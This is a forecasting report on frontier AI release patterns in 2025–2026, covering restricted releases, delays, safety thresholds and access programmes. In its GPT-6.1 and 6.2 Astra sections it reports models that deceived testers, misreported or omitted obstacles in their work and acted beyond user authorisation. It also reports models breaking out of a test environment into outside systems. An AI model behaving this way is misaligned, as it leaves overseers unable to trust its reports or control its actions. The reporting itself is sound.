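The choice of period matters far more for a narrower question, such as whether a lab will release a general-purpose model that has no version on the public API after 30 days. Grok 3, Grok 4.1, Mythos Preview and Muse Spark qualify. Mythos 5 and 5.1 are excluded because developers could call their Fable versions, and the cybersecurity and biology models are excluded because they are specialised. The formula gives a three-month probability of 42% using the whole period, 58% using the seven months since April, which had two cases, and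 0% using May to October, which had none.

A probability of zero is obviously wrong, and the whole period is a better starting point for this question. Most of the increase since April comes from specialised models and from versions of public models that have fewer safeguards. Labs have not been withholding whole general-purpose models increasingly often, and the 95% figure is not evidence that they have.

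### Related launches

The eight cases since April come from only about five product lines, with three from Mythos and two from Rosalind. Once a lab decides to sell a restricted version alongside a public one, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, every update is likely to produce another case. These later cases are weak evidence that a different lab will release a restricted model.

If any new model name can resolve the question, repeated updates should count toward the rate. A forecaster can improve on the formula by looking at each line's release schedule. For example, Mythos 5.1 came 84 days after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. If the question is whether some lab will start restricting models, each line should count only once. With five new lines in seven months, the three-month probability falls from 97% to 88%, which is still too high if the most obvious candidates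 have already started doing so.

### Minor variants and faster release schedules

Small updates increase n but are unlikely to add to k. Four of Google's seven launches between April and October consisted only of Flash or Flash-Lite models, its faster and cheaper lines. Without those four, the estimate for the next launch rises from 29% to 33%. Counting each model name separately would lower the estimate, because OpenAI and Google often release several sizes of a model on one day. The constant-rate formula avoids this problem because it uses the number of cases per month and ignores ordinary launches.

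One weakness of a base rate from past releases is that it assumes labs will keep releasing models at the same pace. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs, treating same-day families as one release. There were 8 from mid-March to the end of 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in 2026 up to 16 July. Part of the increase came from new labs, but individual labs sped up too. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35.

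The count above shows a similar acceleration, from 2.7 launches a month before April 2026 to 4.1 since. The rate of cases rose about 4.3-fold, with launch frequency contributing a factor of 1.5 and the share of launches that were cases contributing 2.8. A forecaster can estimate launch frequency and share separately and multiply them. If labs moved to six launches a month and the share stayed at 26%, λ would be 1.56 and the one-month probability 79%, compared with 63% at the May-to-October rate.

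It is uncertain whether the pace will keep rising. Segreto argues that labs gained some of their speed by switching from occasional flagships to frequent smaller updates, a switch they can make only once. At the time of that count, the gap between Google's releases had widened in 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that Google then put three Gemini 4 models on its API within nine days in November. When the pace varies this much, an average over a short recent period can easily mislead.

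### Models missing from the lists

Lists of releases are most likely to omit models that aren't served through a public API. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not shipped a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. That overlooks both Muse Spark and its successor, which came out a week before the count ended. OpenAI's API changelog has no entry for Codex-Spark, and SpaceXSI's notes list Grok 4.1 Fast but not the Grok 4.1 that app users got two days earlier. A count based only on API changelogs would have missed all four models.

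Labs may also supply models to customers under undisclosed agreements. These deals would be missing from both k and n, so the table gives a minimum for how often labs release models outside their public APIs. They have little effect on the forecast, because the recommended question resolves as yes only if the lab announces the release. Omitting announced releases can distort the forecast, and the best way to avoid this is to check each lab's product pages and launch coverage as well as its API log. If a search found three more cases between May and October, λ would rise from 1 to 1.5 and the one-month probability from 63% to 78%.

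## How often announced models ship, and how late

Frontier labs sometimes announce a model weeks or months before ordinary customers can use it. Of 14 such models announced between February 2024 and October 2026, 11 reached general availability within a year and three have not been released at all. Forecasters can use these models as a second reference class to judge whether an announced model will be released and how long it will take.

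### The announced models

The table includes a model if the lab or its chief executive told the public about it before general availability and didn't rule out a general release. That excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to make generally available. It also excludes Muse Spark and GPT-5.3-Codex, because customers could use both in an app from the first day, though not through the API. The table leaves out Elon Musk's predictions about future Grok models because he often gives dates for versions that xAI hasn't trained yet. He expected Grok 3 by the end of 2024, for example, but xAI launched it on 17 February 2025.

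Sora and Voice Engine are useful evidence of what happens after a lab previews a model. Neither could resolve the question recommended earlier, because it covers text models, while Sora generates video and Voice Engine generates speech.

| Model | Announced | Promised for | Generally available | Days | Reason given for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sora | 15 Feb 2024 | No date | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 | Safety work, computing capacity |
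| OpenAI Voice Engine | 29 Mar 2024 | No date | None found | – | Misuse of cloned voices |
| Meta Llama 3 405B | 18 Apr 2024 | Coming months | 23 Jul 2024 | 96 | Still in training |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 Jun 2024 | Later in 2024 | 4 Nov 2024 | 137 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | 20 Jun 2024 | Later in 2024 | None | – | None |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 20 Dec 2024 | End of January | 31 Jan 2025 | 42 | Safety testing |
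| OpenAI o3 | 20 Dec 2024 | Soon after o3-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 | Plan to fold it into GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 Feb 2025 | Weeks | 27 Feb 2025 | 15 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 Feb 2025 | Months | 7 Aug 2025 | 176 | Harder to integrate than expected |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 31 Mar 2025 | Coming months | 5 Aug 2025 | 127 | More research, then safety tests |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5 Apr 2025 | No date | None | – | Still in training |
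| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Coming weeks | 9 Jul 2026 | Probably under 30 | Limited preview first |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 Aug 2026 | No date | Early Sep 2026 | About 30 | Cybersecurity testing |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late Oct 2026 | No date found | 10 Nov 2026 | About 14 | Cybersecurity defenders first |

Labs mostly kept vague promises about release dates. Of the nine models announced with at least a rough date, eight eventually shipped, compared with three of the five announced without one. Precise dates were less reliable. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic narrowed its release date for Claude 3.5 Haiku to the end of that month, but missed it by four days.

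OpenAI missed several successive release dates for its open-weight model. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the release to later in the summer. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again without setting another date. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss 25 days after that postponement.

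In February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of shipping it as a separate model. He reversed this in early April, and o3 came out 63 days after the February announcement. A forecasting question on whether o3 would ship separately would have been resolved incorrectly if it had been closed early based on that announcement.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over its cyber capabilities but said it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The first organisations got it 27 days later.

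When OpenAI publicly postponed or dropped a model without giving a new date, it usually released the model within about two months. Most of the models that never shipped disappeared without an announcement. Anthropic removed Claude 3.5 Opus from its list of upcoming models in October 2024, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the following month that Anthropic still planned to release it. Meta previewed Behemoth while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve it enough, but Meta never announced that it had abandoned the model. OpenAI avoided promising from the start that it would widely release Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. A long silence seems a worse sign than a public delay, but this pattern rests on only six models, and GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit it.

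### The GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had canceled the October release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision to Reuters, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and Codex and handle harder tasks with less human help.

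The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It was more deceptive in testing and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It would also continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used external tools even when that might be unsafe, according to a Journal passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

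OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced GPT-6.1 Astra before that day. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the company could have announced it on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference. The October date came from the Journal's reporting. OpenAI itself confirmed that it wouldn't release the model and let Jain explain why. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted OpenAI as having previously called "the Astra model" state of the art in computer use, browsing and several other fields. That description matches OpenAI's launch post for the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, almost word for word, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI had already announced GPT-6.1 Astra.

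News outlets also disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that OpenAI "will not release" it. Reece called it a delay, as did Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). Gangwar noted that nothing ruled out a later launch. "Cancelled" fits OpenAI's statement best, but anyone resolving a question with that word in it would have had to choose between these accounts.

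OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra both came out before mid-November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*), so customers did get other models under the 6.1 name. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, in the API and in OpenAI's own products (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). This was 50 days after the cancellation and 17 days after the end of October. For someone who only wanted to know when OpenAI's next top model would arrive, the cancellation meant a delay of a few weeks.

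GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI released it anyway, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a lab will hold back a model because it did worse on one honesty test.

The new model may also be closely related to the cancelled one. Davis (2026), summarising the Journal's article, wrote that OpenAI would use the cancelled model's base model for further research. If GPT-6.2 Astra was built on that base model, a trader could argue that OpenAI had repaired GPT-6.1 Astra and renamed it. Outsiders can't check this, which is another reason to resolve questions by model name.

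### Estimating time to release when some models have not shipped

If this table had been made on 30 June 2025, it would have listed 11 models, six of which had shipped. Of the other five, Voice Engine and Claude 3.5 Opus had been announced more than a year earlier, but GPT-5, the open-weight model and Behemoth had been announced less than five months earlier and might still ship on a normal schedule.

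Leaving the five unshipped models out of the six-month share gives 5 in 6 (83%), which is too high because it counts only models that shipped. Counting all five as failures gives 5 in 11 (45%), which is too low because three of them hadn't yet had six months to ship.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, counts each model only for the time that the forecaster has been able to observe it. It works as follows:

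1. For each model, write down the number of days from announcement to release, or to the present if it hasn't shipped.
2. Put the release times in order. Just before each one, count the models that had been observed for at least that long and were still unshipped. Call this number n, and call the number released that day d.
3. The share of those models that stayed unshipped is 1 − d/n.
4. Multiply these shares together to get S(t), the estimated share of all models still unshipped after t days:

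S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every release time up to t

The multiplication works because a model is unshipped after 100 days only if it was unshipped after 50 days and stayed unshipped for 50 more. A model observed for only 86 days, which statisticians call censored, still helps to estimate the early steps but leaves the count after day 86.

| Days after announcement | Model released | n | 1 − d/n | Share still unshipped |
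|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | GPT-4.5 | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 42 | o3-mini | 10 | 9/10 | 82% |
| 96 | Llama 3 405B | 7 | 6/7 | 70% |
| 117 | o3 | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 137 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 4/5 | 47% |
| 298 | Sora | 3 | 2/3 | 31% |

Between day 42 and day 96, n falls by three instead of one. One of the three is o3-mini, which was released. The other two, Behemoth and the open-weight model, drop out because they had been waiting for only 86 and 91 days. GPT-5 drops out for the same reason after day 138.

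The share shipped is 100% minus the last column. A full year has now passed for all three models, so the estimate can be compared with what happened. The table below counts one, three, six and twelve months as 30, 91, 183 and 365 days.

| Shipped within | Estimate on 30 June 2025 | Actual result for the same 11 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 9% | 29% |
| 3 months | 18% | 18% | 36% |
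| 6 months | 53% | 64% | 71% |
| 12 months | 69% | 73% | 79% |

The six-month estimate was somewhat low because GPT-5 and the open-weight model both shipped within that time, but it was still closer than the estimate from either of the easy methods. For all 14 models, the calculation is simple division, because each has either shipped or gone a full year without shipping.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 14 models. Eleven shipped within 12 months, and the 95% interval for that share is about 52% to 92%. The one-month share also depends on when GPT-6 Astra became widely available. OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised everyone else access "over the coming days". If the wider release took more than three days, the one-month share falls from 29% to 21%.

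Nine of the 14 models had not shipped three months after they were announced, and five of those nine (56%) shipped in the next three months. Of the four still unreleased after six months, only Sora shipped within a year of its announcement. A model that is still unreleased more than six months after its announcement probably has no more than about a 25% chance of shipping in the next six months.

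All three models from 2026 arrived within about a month, while only one of the earlier 11 did. Labs may have become faster, but in 2026 they were also mostly announcing finished or nearly finished models that they wanted to test or share with selected users first. Meta, by contrast, announced Llama 3 405B and Behemoth during training. The 2026 cases are therefore the better guide for a finished model in a limited preview. Based on those three cases, the rule of succession gives such a model a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, chance of release within about a month. The earlier cases are more relevant for a model still in training.

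### Delay, replacement and cancellation

A question about a delayed model can still resolve yes if the model is released before the deadline, so the outcome depends mostly on how much time is left. A question on whether o3 would be released by the end of March 2025 would have resolved no, but with a deadline at the end of April it would have resolved yes.

A lab may release a successor under another name instead of the model it promised. Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, 336 days after Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus. A question about Anthropic's next Opus model would resolve as yes, even though one that named Claude 3.5 Opus would resolve as no. If successors count as the promised model, the share released within 12 months rises from 79% to 86%. Meta launched Muse Spark 368 days after previewing Behemoth, and the share would be 93% if it had launched slightly sooner. However, it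 is debatable whether Muse Spark is Behemoth's successor, because it belongs to a new family and Meta didn't publish its weights.

Even when a model clearly ships, a change in its name or version can make a forecasting question hard to resolve. Meta announced its largest Llama 3 model in April 2024 and released it as Llama 3.1 405B. In December 2024, OpenAI released Sora to customers as a faster version called Sora Turbo. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, that the released o3 was not the same model ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. A question should specify whether a renamed or retrained version counts, and for most purposes such a version should count.

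A question that names a cancelled model normally resolves no, but it should stay open until its deadline because a cancelled model can still ship, as o3 did. Wording is especially important for the three GPT-6.1 models. "Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of November 2026?" resolves no, but "Will OpenAI release a GPT-6.1 model?" resolves yes because of Sol and Terra. A question about any new Astra model also resolves yes, because of GPT-6.2.

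Cancelled models should stay in the Kaplan–Meier calculation as unshipped. If a model is dropped from the count on the day the lab cancels it, the formula treats it as one that would have shipped at the same pace as the others. If Voice Engine, Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth had all left the count on day 100, the estimated share of models shipped within 12 months would be 100% for the full table.

None of these outcomes necessarily counts under the recommended wording. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count because OpenAI never released it, and a delayed model counts only if some customers already have it.

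### Cancelled plans that never become public

Labs don't have to tell anyone about a model they decide not to release. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper the day before a conference where many developers hoped to see it. Reece guessed that OpenAI had coordinated the article to lower expectations. If so, a similar cancellation in a quieter month might have stayed private.

The 79% figure therefore applies only to models that a lab has announced. It is probably too high for a model known only from a rumour or a leaked plan, because most failures in that larger group are not public. If labs had secretly cancelled three more models like GPT-6.1 Astra during the period, adding all four to the table would lower the 12-month share to 11 in 18, or 61%.

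The table also has errors in the other direction. Labs announce most models on the day they release them, so many plans that went smoothly are missing too. The table lists well-known cases, and it probably includes too many failures because famous failures are easier to remember than promises kept on time. These errors matter less for a model that the lab has publicly announced, and the table is a reasonable place to start for such a model.

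## Capability thresholds and restricted access

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it or limit the release. In 2026, these thresholds only partly predicted which models stayed off the public API. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it at the highest level in its policy, and promised API access within days. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of an ability for which its policy has no threshold.

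### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in late May, and that summer it applied the same definition of Critical to Astra.

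OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The group can also ask for slower tests, such as trials by outside experts. If the model is over the threshold, the group reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the terms of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

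Restricted access is one possible safeguard. OpenAI lists three ways to argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches misuse in time, or the people with access can be trusted. Vetting users can therefore allow a lab to release a model whose refusals are easy to bypass, but may be unnecessary if the refusals are strong.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to release. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

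The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a rewrite in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. It clarified in April that it could still choose to pause.

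| Threshold | What the lab plans or has to do | Effect on outside access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology or cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse, security controls | No release until the safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI: High in AI self-improvement | Security controls | No specific limit |
| OpenAI: Critical in any area | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release during the halt |
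| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, monitoring for ways round them, security controls | Vetting only for users exempt from the classifiers |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | The same protections over a wider range of uses | As above |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Published reports on behaviour, monitoring and risk | No specific limit |
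| Anthropic: automated research | Security projects, internal monitoring, external review | No specific limit |

None of these thresholds requires a lab to sell a model only to vetted customers. OpenAI's thresholds can delay a release, and its Critical threshold can in principle stop one indefinitely, but in either case OpenAI can go ahead once it judges its safeguards good enough.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

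Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems before giving it to staff on 24 February 2026. It had never taken this step before. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and made it available to a small number of partners doing defensive security work.

In testing, Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model also wrote working attacks on them without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks, and Mythos Preview became the first to complete one called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

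Anthropic said in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in every area the policy covers, and expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model generally. A forecaster who looked only at the policy's thresholds would have predicted a general release.

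Anthropic gave launch partners and about 40 other organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, which it backed with up to $100 million in API credits. Users included AWS, Cloudflare, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks. A later expansion added organisations from over fifteen countries and brought the total to roughly 200, but ordinary developers still could not buy the model.

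Anthropic said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of similar ability more widely. It did so 63 days later with Fable 5. The statement was therefore a poor guide to when the public would get a model as capable, although it was reliable about Mythos Preview itself.

### The dispute over Mythos's abilities

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected that it had restricted access for commercial reasons. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and that OpenAI had released it without a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found clear progress in exploiting security flaws, but less certain progress in finding them.

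To measure the first ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos Preview was much better, and gave two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received, and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

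The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This only partly supports the sceptics, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching for one in a large program.

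Their best example is curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer tool. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Partners were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

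The curl result does little to weaken the case for restricting the model. An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working attack. If older models could already find most flaws, a model that is much better at building attacks adds more danger, because it can exploit flaws that attackers can already find. Epoch AI thought that wide access to Mythos's abilities would probably have forced software makers to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That supports giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't show how long it needed to be.

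Anthropic relied on its own tests when it decided to restrict the model, before most outsiders could run theirs, so the dispute would have done little to help predict the restriction. The dispute is more useful for predicting how long a restriction will last. If rivals can match a model within months, the lab that withholds it loses sales while the restriction provides less and less protection.

### A public Fable and a restricted Mythos

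Anthropic developed the safeguarded Fable models so it could release Mythos-level abilities more broadly. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz still called Fable 5 the best publicly available model.

The underlying model was also more capable than the one Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Because Anthropic now had safeguards it was willing to rely on, it did not withhold the whole model this time.

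In later versions, the public loses little capability outside the risky areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene.

Anthropic could also restrict access without using a separate name. Security teams can apply for the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of its ordinary models, and neither has a Mythos version. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on the CVE Rediscovery test, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1, so ability alone doesn't determine which models get a restricted name. If Anthropic moved its top model to the same arrangement, vetted customers would keep their extra access, but a count of separately named models would miss new cases. Forecasters should allow for this when they extrapolate from the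 regular Mythos updates.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model then in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

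Some Astra training and testing already met the new rules and continued. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in July, when models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run, which was for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also estimated there that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

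On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known browser flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While working on that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took over the computer running it.

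OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. A forecaster who read the framework literally might have expected a much longer delay while OpenAI wrote new standards.

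Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got Astra first, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI gave no exact date for the API but promised developers access within days, well within the 30-day limit recommended above. On the same day, in *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

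In a second restriction, meant to last longer, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. News coverage of "limited access" could refer to either restriction, but only the one on the whole model affects whether Astra is on the public API.

Safeguards probably explain the difference from Mythos Preview. OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High. Anthropic released Mythos-level abilities to the public only after building the Fable safeguards. Rivals' releases may also have contributed, since under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group must consider the risk already present from other companies' models.

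### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme lets approved customers use abilities that a lab blocks for everyone else. Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. OpenAI has the Daybreak programmes for cybersecurity and a separate one for its GPT-Rosalind models.

Anthropic was planning tiered access well before it had a Mythos model. In October 2024, it described tiers in which it would check whether a partner was trustworthy and whether the intended use was beneficial, then adjust the safeguards accordingly (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also monitors Mythos customers for misuse after approving them, and by default keeps their data for 30 days to do so.

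The first restricted release takes a lot of work because the lab has to write the rules, vet applicants, agree terms and set up monitoring. Most of this is already in place for the next one. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to "future models" as well as current ones, so it already has a way to offer the next restricted version. OpenAI can reuse safeguards under its framework and expects most releases to need few new ones. The lab still has to test each model, but it doesn't have to find a new set of customers.

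An existing restricted-access programme makes another restricted-access version more likely, but it should make a lab less likely to withhold a whole model. Strict safeguards on a public model also block the defenders who most need its help, and a lab with a programme can give them a version with looser safeguards while selling the safeguarded model to everyone else. OpenAI accepted that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, and offered Daybreak Blue as the way to avoid this.

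### How often a crossed threshold led to restriction

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are the best test, because Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI dates its first model rated High to February 2026, the month it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. It has explicitly rated GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra as High, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were probably High too, since they came between GPT-5.3-Codex and those models.

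| Model | Cybersecurity rating | First users | Public API | Cyber version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | App users | After 19 days | None found |
| GPT-5.4 | Probably High | General public | At or near launch | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably High | General public | At or near launch | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Invited organisations | Probably within 30 days | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
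| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Daybreak Access organisations | Promised within days | GPT-6 Cyber |

Three of the five models were not on the public API on release day, but probably all five were within 30 days. By the rule of succession, the next such model has a (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, chance of staying off the API for more than 30 days. If Sol's preview lasted more than 30 days, the estimate rises to 29%.

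For comparison, 4 of the roughly 70 launches from January 2025 to October 2026 involved a general-purpose model with no public version after 30 days, which gives 7% by the same formula. The estimate for threshold crossings is about twice as high because the formula was applied to a very short record. The actual counts are 0 of 5 for threshold crossings and 4 of about 70 for launches. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 is reasonable, and anything higher needs other evidence.

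Anthropic's thresholds don't provide a stronger signal of restricted access. The company believes its threshold for misaligned AI applied to some models before Mythos Preview, and it responded with risk reports and monitoring. Mythos Preview also met that threshold, but Anthropic restricted access to it for cybersecurity reasons.

A crossed threshold is much better evidence that a restricted version will follow. Four of the five OpenAI models have a Cyber version, so the rule of succession gives a 5/7 (71%) chance that the next one will too. GPT-5.6 Cyber came 29 days after Sol's public release, and GPT-6 Cyber, dated 5 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, came 63 days after Astra's launch. Similar gaps after GPT-6.2 Astra would put another Cyber model between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only 12 days before GPT-6.2 Astra and may not want to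 replace it so soon.

The count of eight cases since April also omits GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber. If both qualify, the rate rises to 10 cases in seven months. The probability of at least one case then rises from 68% to 76% within a month, and from 97% to 99% within three months.

The lab's statement about who will get the model is usually more informative than the rating. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview and OpenAI's about Sol and Astra proved accurate, but the one about GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark did not.

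## Government intervention in releases

In June 2026 the US government twice changed who could use a lab's newest models. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to take both offline. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first as a small preview. The public had Fable 5 back by 1 July and got GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Neither intervention produced a case under the 30-day rule recommended above, but they could easily have decided the answer to a question with a shorter limit.

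### The executive order of 2 June

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models before their release and had completed more than 40 such evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

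Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a lab can ask whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of cyber capabilities. The lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the lab and the government choose together. The process is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without a statute to support them.

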